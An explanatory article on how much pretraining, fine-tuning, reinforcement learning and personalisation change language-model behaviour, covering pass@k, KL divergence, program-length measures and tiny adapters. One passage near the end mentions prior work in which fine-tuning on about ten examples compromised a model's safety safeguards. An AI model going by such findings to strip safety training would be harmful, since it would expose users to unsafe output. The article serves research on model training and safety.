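# How much fine-tuning and personalisation change a pretrained language model's behaviour

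## Training stages, personalisation and ways to measure change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, a program picks one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. The first stage, pretraining on a vast body of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. Many products then add personalisation, which fits the answers to one user.

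Researchers disagree about how much the later steps change a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mainly selects how it expresses them. Other researchers report abilities after post-training that the base model seems to have lacked. Some of this disagreement is factual, but much of it arises because people use the word "change" for different things and measure them under different conditions.

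### One question, four systems

The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page, gives the prompt "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" to two versions of Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. The base version treats the prompt as the opening of a document, which could plausibly continue with the rest of a forum post, a string of similar questions or a reply. In the page's clearest example, the base version responded to a request for three causes of World War I with text laid out like a homework-help website, including user names, ID numbers and timestamps.

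An instruction-tuned version responds to the sentence as a request for advice. It addresses the user, acknowledges the stress, lists suggestions under headings and then stops.

A reasoning model writes a thinking trace before it answers, in which it might list possible causes of the overload and compare remedies. Developers train models to do this largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. A program can't check advice about workload in the same way, so better maths scores are weak evidence of better advice.

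Personalisation usually changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone, although some systems train a small set of extra weights for each user. For example, an assistant might store a note that a user is a nurse on night shifts who likes short replies. With this note inserted into the prompt, the assistant's answer might be three sentences about swapping shifts. Deleting the note restores the assistant's general behaviour.

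### What each stage trains

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights to raise the probability of each actual next token in running text, or formally to lower the average of −log p(next token). Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the scale because its developers released the data and checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

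Mid-training keeps the next-token objective and narrows the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, on more specialised material with some general text mixed in. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, rich in maths, code and question answering. It raised the score of the version with 7 billion weights from 23.5 to 59.8 on a group of maths benchmarks, and from 19.8 to 31.9 on code.

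Ettinger and colleagues also included instructions with answers and thinking traces in the mix to prepare the model for post-training, and they released the result as "Olmo 3 Base". A published base model may therefore have already seen plenty of assistant-like text, which is a reason for caution about any claim that post-training merely brings out what a model learned from ordinary text in pretraining.

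Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. It uses the same calculation as pretraining, applied to the tokens of the example answer, so the model learns to imitate such answers. People or other models can write the examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that about 2.3 million reasoning traces for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

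Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective as expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. With both methods, the model tends towards the kinds of answers the judges preferred. If they preferred confident answers, it tends to answer confidently even where a hedged answer would be more accurate.

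Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems with an automatic check and no example answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the check returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The common algorithm GRPO then makes attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely and the rest less likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formulates the objective as maximising the expected reward. After training, the model answers problems of that type correctly more often. It learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, because its own attempts are the only training material.

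Developers do not always run these stages in the same order, so "post-trained" models can have quite different training histories, even within one family. Olmo 3's reasoning version went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, while its "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Its instruct version started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint and then learned to answer without a reasoning trace.

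### Reach, frequency and style

Post-training can change which answers a model can produce, how often it produces them, and their style. These can change separately. Suppose a base model produces a sensible plan for an overworked user in one sample out of fifty, and a tuned model does so in forty-nine out of fifty. This large change in frequency is what matters to the user, but the base model could already produce the plan. Adding headings and sympathetic openings changes the style. To show that post-training has changed which answers are possible, the tuned model must give a good answer that the base model doesn't produce in any practical number of attempts.

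For problems with checkable answers, researchers tell reach from frequency with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average of this over its problems. Take a benchmark of just two. The base model solves each of them 2% of the time. The tuned model solves one 80% of the time and the other never.

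| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 4 | 8% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The top row shows a twentyfold improvement, but the bottom row shows that the tuned model no longer solves half the benchmark. Both results are correct, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve. Pass@k also has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the tuned model's average success rate of 40% into the formula gives a pass@256 of practically 100%, because the average hides the problem it never solves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and lower the score at high k because of this kind of polarisation, which pushes success rates towards certainty on some problems and towards zero on others.

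A model's reach depends on how many attempts it is allowed. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that with unlimited attempts, pass@k becomes the share of problems with any non-zero success rate. By that standard, even random typing would solve every problem. A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate of about 2.3%. The base model in the table, with a success rate of 2%, would fail all 128 attempts at a given problem in about one run out of thirteen.

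A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning, and more attempts mean more lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on school maths problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the tuned model did so for 23 of its 25. This suggests that lucky guesses are not a serious problem at ordinary numbers of attempts, but they can be at much larger ones. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) increased the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312 and found that the newly "solved" problems were guesses.

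### KL divergence

Pass@k needs a checker. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two models without one, by how differently they predict the next token. With p for the tuned model's probabilities and q for the base model's, it is the sum over all tokens of p × (ln p − ln q). Suppose only two words can come next. The base model gives them 50% each and the tuned model 90% and 10%. The sum is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

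in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical predictions give zero. Swap the two models and the figure is 0.51, so the direction matters, and papers differ on it. The RLHF penalty puts the tuned model first. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the base model first, and found that KL divergence on a newly trained task predicts how much a model forgets of its other tasks. The fit was very close in a small image-classification experiment (R² of 0.96) and looser in language models (0.71).

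KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions have moved, but not whether the change is in reach, frequency or style. An average over a whole answer can also hide where in the answer the predictions changed. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning and found that the divergence peaked within the first two tokens of the answer. After that, the models largely agreed when given the same preceding text. Without changing any weights, the researchers forced the base Olmo 3 7B to begin its answer with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay", and its accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. The reinforcement-learning version scored 75%.

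### Why comparisons mislead

Most studies compare a base model's score with that of its tuned version. The difference measures the effect of tuning only if everything else is equal, which it rarely is, because the two models are suited to different kinds of text.

Prompt format alone can produce a gap between the scores of a base model and a tuned one. Liu and colleagues tested Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% on the bare questions, 26.5% with the Qwen chat template, 23.8% after four worked examples, and 0.0% with a template that asked for reasoning between tags. A tuned model that scored 40% would appear to have gained about 2 points or 40, depending on which prompt the base model was given. Always dropping the template would not fix the problem, because the Llama and DeepSeek base models in the same study answered questions more readily with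 one.

Few-shot examples are solved questions placed before the real one to show a base model what kind of text to continue. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gave its base models two examples (who wrote *1984* and what the capital of France is) and its instruct models a chat-formatted instruction with no examples, so any difference in the answers could come from the examples. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt without examples, which is a cleaner comparison but favours the model that trained on that prompt. A finding that holds under both methods is much stronger evidence than one that holds under only one.

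A benchmark score also depends on whether the scoring program can find the answer in the model's text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) gives an example in which the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the tuned model puts the letter B in a typeset box. Both answers are right, but a scorer that reads only boxes marks only the second as correct. On 500 science questions, that scorer measured a gain of 30.6 points from reinforcement learning, while a scorer that accepted either form measured 9.8. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, 82% of the reported gain came from the change in format. Almost none of it did for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, so the correction does not carry over from one model to another. Ettinger and colleagues found a more extreme case while testing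 mid-training data. When the data included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model began printing them in its answers, and its score on the school maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scorer could no longer parse the output.

Temperature controls how far sampling strays from the most likely token. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's predictions more concentrated, so the same temperature can produce varied samples from the base model and nearly identical ones from the tuned model. When Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its randomness matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that one tuned model's pass@256 on 120 competition problems was 58.25%, 61.40% and 59.10% at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which makes a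 three-point difference between models hard to interpret.

Pooling results across temperatures has a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination at one temperature and 73.3% across thirteen, a difference of four problems out of 30. They call Qwen3-4B a base model, although it had already been through post-training. This usage is common enough that it is worth checking what "base" means in any given paper.

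Answer length can also distort comparisons, because longer answers give the model more computation and a token limit cuts some of them off. Forcing the "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo 3's average answer from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, which might have explained the gain. Wang, Dravid and colleagues therefore cut all answers to equal lengths and rescored them, and the forced opening still scored higher at 1,000 tokens and above. Other openings doubled the length but lowered the score. Few studies make this check, and their token limits vary widely. The template experiment by Liu and colleagues used 3,000 tokens, while the pass@k curves by Yue and colleagues used 16,384. Pass@k counts attempts regardless of length, so if a tuned model writes four times as much per attempt, its 64 attempts use about as much computation as the base model's 256.

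## How little information it takes to adapt a pretrained model

If post-training mainly selects among abilities that a model already has, it should need little information. Researchers have tested this by counting training examples, prompt tokens, trained weights and, most recently, bits. The amounts are often tiny, but they can still change behaviour a great deal.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

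*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named the hypothesis that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without any preference tuning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

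The tuned model often lost track in longer conversations, so Zhou and colleagues added just 30 example dialogues to its training data. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. When they increased a smaller model's training set up to sixteenfold, ChatGPT's helpfulness scores for its answers levelled off, so more data of the same kind seemed to add little.

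Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, adapted base models without training them. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of general instructions and three example answers before the user's question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. Llama 2 70B also scored slightly higher than its tuned version. The weaker Llama 2 7B rose from 2.90 with a bare template to 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for its tuned version.

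Lin and colleagues also had a tuned model write answers, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens outside the top three set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". Words that carried the facts of the answer mostly matched the base model's first choice.

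Both studies date from 2023 and relied largely on judges' assessments of chat answers. Lin and colleagues wrote that tuning may still be necessary for coding and mathematics.

### Adaptation as the shortest program

It is hard to compare the amount of information in 1,000 examples, a 1,011-token prompt and an adapter (a small set of added weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed). Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all three into the length of a computer program.

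They define a task T as a range of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. In school maths, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score d, given a model, is then

C(T at d | model) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T when it can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length.

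A program that solved 90% of school maths problems without a pretrained model would presumably be very long, because it would need its own code for reading English and planning a solution. If a short program can do as well using a pretrained model, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. In terms of program length, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

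To turn training data into a program, one writes a script that contains the examples in compressed form, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself is used to compress the examples, and a token to which it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% therefore takes one bit, and one with a probability near 100% takes almost none. For an adapter, the program contains the added weights, normally at 16 bits each. For a prompt, it contains the compressed prompt and a few lines of code that put it before each question. The program's length includes the script but not Python or its public libraries.

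Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to base versions of Olmo 3 and of SmolLM3, another open model, with 3 billion weights. With no adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school maths benchmark GSM8K. These are some of the shortest programs they found:

| Base model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
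| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 5 million bits | 67.6%, its best |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

The 545 bytes (4,360 bits) in the top row are only about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. Much of that may not be about maths, because the script for a prompt method alone takes 3,704 bits. If a prompt produced this result, as it did for most of the shortest programs, the compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits.

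All of these lengths are upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task and researchers can only measure the programs they build. A working program of 4,358 bits proves that 4,358 bits are enough, but a shorter one may exist. The small numbers in the table are therefore more informative than the large ones, which could be far above the minimum. SmolLM3's 50 billion bits is roughly the size of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so its best score apparently came from a program that stored the entire tuned model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the training data at about 30 million bits, so a program with the data and the exact training recipe could in principle rebuild the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length.

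They then repeated the measurement on post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose to 82.8%, and for both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets a short program reach it.

This last result is weaker than it looks, because the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K in post-training. Any maths examples the base model needs count towards the size of its program. The post-trained model has already absorbed such examples into its weights, which the definition doesn't count, so part of the saving comes from moving information out of the program and into the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and add translation and sentence-inference tests to separate this effect from the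 rest of the saving. Their base checkpoints also predate mid-training, which greatly improved Olmo 3 7B's maths scores, so that stage probably accounts for some of the saving too.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The most extreme result comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. A standard adapter of the kind called LoRA has at least 3 million trainable weights on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Their version, TinyLoRA, can go down to one. It replaces each weight matrix W with

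W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W itself, and each P is a random matrix that never changes. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many matrices can share. Thirteen of them at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes. They still alter weights throughout the network, so this is a different finding from the sparsity of weight updates, which a later section covers.

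Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. Training just 13 parameters raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that SFT pushes a model to reproduce every token of an example answer, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. A tiny adapter can't store all of that. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt. The GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Features of an answer that don't affect the reward tend to cancel out over many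 attempts.

A 26-byte update, about as long as the phrase "show your working carefully", can select one of 2²⁰⁸ settings of the existing network, and what the model does at that setting depends on the weights that were already there. The update is too small to hold a multiplication table, a list of theorems, or a method of solving equations for which the model had none of the parts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed the style, perhaps by making the answers longer. They did not test this directly, but it fits the "Okay" experiment by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, in which forcing the opening of a base model's answers was enough to improve its maths.

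The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained as an assistant, so the 13 numbers cover only the last step in adapting it to maths problems. Its starting score on GSM8K is also uncertain. The paper's text gives 76%, but a results table that takes its baselines from an earlier study gives 88.2%. Measured from 88.2%, training 13 numbers on a harder set of problems added less than four points. The gains are clearer on more difficult tests. The average across six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trainable.

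Llama models responded much less, barely improving with fewer than five trained numbers and needing about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, and some Qwen models improve at maths even when the training rewards are random. The figure of 13 therefore depends heavily on the model and is not a general estimate of how many trained numbers a model needs to learn to reason.

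Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to programming, general knowledge and database queries, again with a Qwen model. They first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny adapter to imitate it and rounded the tiny adapter's weights to five possible values. The tiny adapters kept 84% to 97% of the larger ones' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Training a tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning worked less well, with training rewards about 10% lower in maths. A behaviour that can be stored in a tiny adapter can therefore still be easier to find with a larger one.

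Zhu and colleagues wanted short adapters because they can't memorise many answers. If an adapter takes C bits and does well on m training problems, its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is unlikely to be lower by much more than

√(C × ln 2 / 2m)

which is the main term of their bound. With 450,000 problems, a 5,000-bit adapter gives a margin of about 6 percentage points. For a million-bit adapter it would be 88 points, which guarantees almost nothing. In all four domains, the accuracy they could guarantee was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. This shows that the tiny adapters had picked up something general about the tasks, at least for problems drawn from the same source.

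### Data scaling and the output layer

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples and found that accuracy P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the fitted curve is accuracy (%) = 19.47 × D^(1/7.66), where D is the number of training examples. This gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. On code, ten times the data improved the same model's score by only about 10% in relative terms. Performance keeps improving, but each further gain takes more data. Raghavendra later described further supervised fine-tuning as useful but costly for the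 improvement it brings.

GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The hypothesis seems to be a good description of how a model learns formatting, but a poor one of how it learns reasoning and arithmetic.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the original evidence. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. On the GSM8K test, the first scored 14.7% and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it rated the first model's answer better 84.4% of the time and the second's better 0.24% of the time. These ratings can't show that 1,000 general examples are enough for maths, and the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found with ChatGPT as the grader might reflect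 the same flaw in grading.

Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended. Its accuracy on questions that combined one of these events with another fact rose from 12% to 37%. A version they had first trained on multi-step questions improved from 27% to 55%. This refutes the claim that models learn all their knowledge in pretraining, though Zhou and colleagues had made the weaker claim that they learn it "almost entirely" in pretraining.

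Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score for this reason. Olmo 3 32B needs at most 4,358 bits to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. The program that reached 78.4% was about 275 times longer, and even their largest programs did not do much better. A short program therefore achieves most of the improvement and the rest requires a much longer one, which is compatible with the power law. But this defends a weaker hypothesis than the one Raghavendra and colleagues attacked. The new definition requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score without fixing either, so it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis. The finding that reasoning keeps improving beyond a handful of examples still holds.

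Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by where in the network a change takes place. A language model's output layer, its last step, turns the model's final internal state into a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained a correction to this layer alone to make the base version of Llama 2 imitate the tuned version.

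The correction cut the 7-billion-weight model's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 66% to zero, the same as in the tuned version. It raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths benchmark from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the tuned version. Across two model sizes, the output layer recovered an average of 58% of the improvement in maths.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the total cost of three batches of pastries, which come to $204, $160 and $330. The base model adds up the wrong numbers. With the new output layer, it sets out the steps like the tuned model and works out all three costs correctly, but gives the total as $894. The tuned model gives the correct total, $694. Here the new output layer was enough to reproduce the layout of a good answer but not to get the addition right, which presumably depended on changes to earlier layers.

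Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what an output layer can read off. When they tried output-layer training on Olmo 3 7B, it gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. An output layer has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary, so correcting it takes a large change, whereas TinyLoRA alters layers deep in the network with a very small one. Their result shows that output-layer training is a poor way to find short programs, but it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' finding that some of the improvement in reasoning requires changes before the output layer.

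### Short descriptions and large changes

A change that can be described in a few hundred bytes can still have a large effect on behaviour. The instruction "Give the opposite of the correct answer" has 39 characters, or 312 bits before compression, and a model that obeyed it would reverse every yes-or-no answer it gave. Memorising a random 1,000-digit number would require about 3,300 bits of new information, over ten times as much, but would change the model's behaviour only when someone asked for that number.

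Counting changed tokens can mislead in the same way. Tuning often promotes tokens such as "cannot" and "sorry". Once an answer to a dangerous request opens with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", a base model is also likely to continue with a refusal. The comparison by Lin and colleagues could then count nearly all the later tokens as unchanged, even though the user gets a refusal instead of instructions.

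A small adjustment can greatly change how safely a model behaves. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safeguards. They also attached their output-layer correction to a model that had lost its safety training, and recovered 88% of the training's effect.

A short program shows that most of the information needed for the new behaviour was already in the model. Researchers still disagree about whether that makes the ability new. Zhu and colleagues describe their tiny adapters as giving the model "new capabilities", because its accuracy on unseen problems rises well above where it started. By the definition of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the same adapters are evidence that the model already contained most of what it needed. The length of the program can't settle this, because we can't tell from it whether the unadapted model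 would have produced the correct answers given hundreds of attempts.

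## What reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model far more likely to solve a maths or programming problem at the first attempt. Yue and colleagues found that when the trained model and its base model each get hundreds of attempts at a problem, the trained model usually solves fewer problems. Later studies have found exceptions. Other researchers have tried to reproduce the first-attempt gain from the base model without retraining it, which gives some idea of what the gain consists of.

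### Coverage before and after training

In their main comparison, Yue and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights against versions trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, with a reward only for the correct final answer. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six maths benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K's school problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

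With one attempt, the trained models scored higher than their base models. The base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models trained with stronger recipes started up to 30 points ahead on the 2024 AIME, but their base models still overtook them. The same reversal occurred for programming and for maths problems with images, but the starting models in those tests had already been through some post-training, so the results don't show what happens to a true base model.

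In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it along the way, both on these problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
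| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled first-attempt accuracy on new problems and reduced coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 16 points of accuracy on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, where coverage fell by more than 4 points. Much of the coverage loss therefore came late, when the model seems to have been overfitting to its 2,000 training problems. The choice of algorithm also made a small difference. Of the six that Yue and colleagues tried, Reinforce++ gave slightly higher coverage than the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems. A loss of coverage is common in these experiments but not inevitable, and it is usually much smaller than the gain in first-attempt accuracy.

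The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

These counts depend on the correct answers coming from real solutions. Besides checking school problems, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems, after removing any problems that the model could guess without reasoning. The base model had at least one sound derivation for five of six problems, not counting one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Their standard was not very strict. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 2 × 234 as 805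 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer of 73.

They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was about the same as for the base model's own most likely answers, which suggests that training had selected answers the base model was already likely to produce. This test used only two AIME problems, so it supports the other results but adds little to them.

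### Problems with no correct attempt

GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, which might explain why training leaves a model's limits where they were. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace this to the formula that decides how far GRPO strengthens or weakens each attempt:

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

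When every attempt fails, each reward equals the average and the result is zero.

If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time, so training will probably never reinforce the solution. But in a test with 1,024 attempts, the base model would solve the problem about 64% of the time. Training on easier problems also makes other approaches more common, and these can displace the rare one that works. Together, these effects would produce the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found.

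In distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning, a student model learns to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model. This avoids the problem because the traces can contain solutions that the student would never have found. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled version scored higher at every number of attempts, including the largest. The extra coverage came from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so this result doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 got its own abilities.

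Cai and colleagues combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find those near its limit, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Averaged over five models and three maths benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions supplied information that the model's own attempts did not, although the paper's title credits reinforcement learning. At least three of the five "base" models had already been through post-training.

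### When coverage grows

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known claim that reinforcement learning can widen coverage unaided, reporting that it does so if training lasts long enough. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 maths problems and compared their coverage at 1,024 attempts before and after training.

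On most maths benchmarks, first-attempt accuracy rose and coverage fell, as in the earlier study. On BoxNet, a task from the puzzle collection Reasoning Gym, Qwen's first-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%. Gemma's coverage also rose, though its first-attempt accuracy fell. Other results depended on the model and the data. On the 2025 AIME, coverage rose for one of the two models and fell for the other. On a programming benchmark, adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change. Cheng and colleagues conclude, as *ProRL* does, that coverage tends to grow most where the base model rarely succeeds.

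A jump from 34% to 51% could come entirely from the model succeeding more often on problems it could already solve on rare attempts, rather than from a new ability. For example, if its success rate on a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, its chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 87%.

Cheng and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Its chance of success on a problem is the sum, over all valid strategies, of

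(probability of choosing the strategy) × (probability of a correct answer with it)

In the idealised limit, reinforcement learning keeps only the strategies that the training problems favour most, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. Suppose a base model uses strategy A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, and the training problems favour A and B equally. The trained model then uses A about 74% of the time, B 26% and C never. If a new problem can be solved only with C, the chance of solving it within 64 attempts falls from 96% to zero. If the training problems had favoured C instead, training would have greatly widened coverage on problems of that kind.

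The list of strategies in this model is fixed from the start, so the mathematics proves that coverage can grow without new strategies, but not that real training never creates them.

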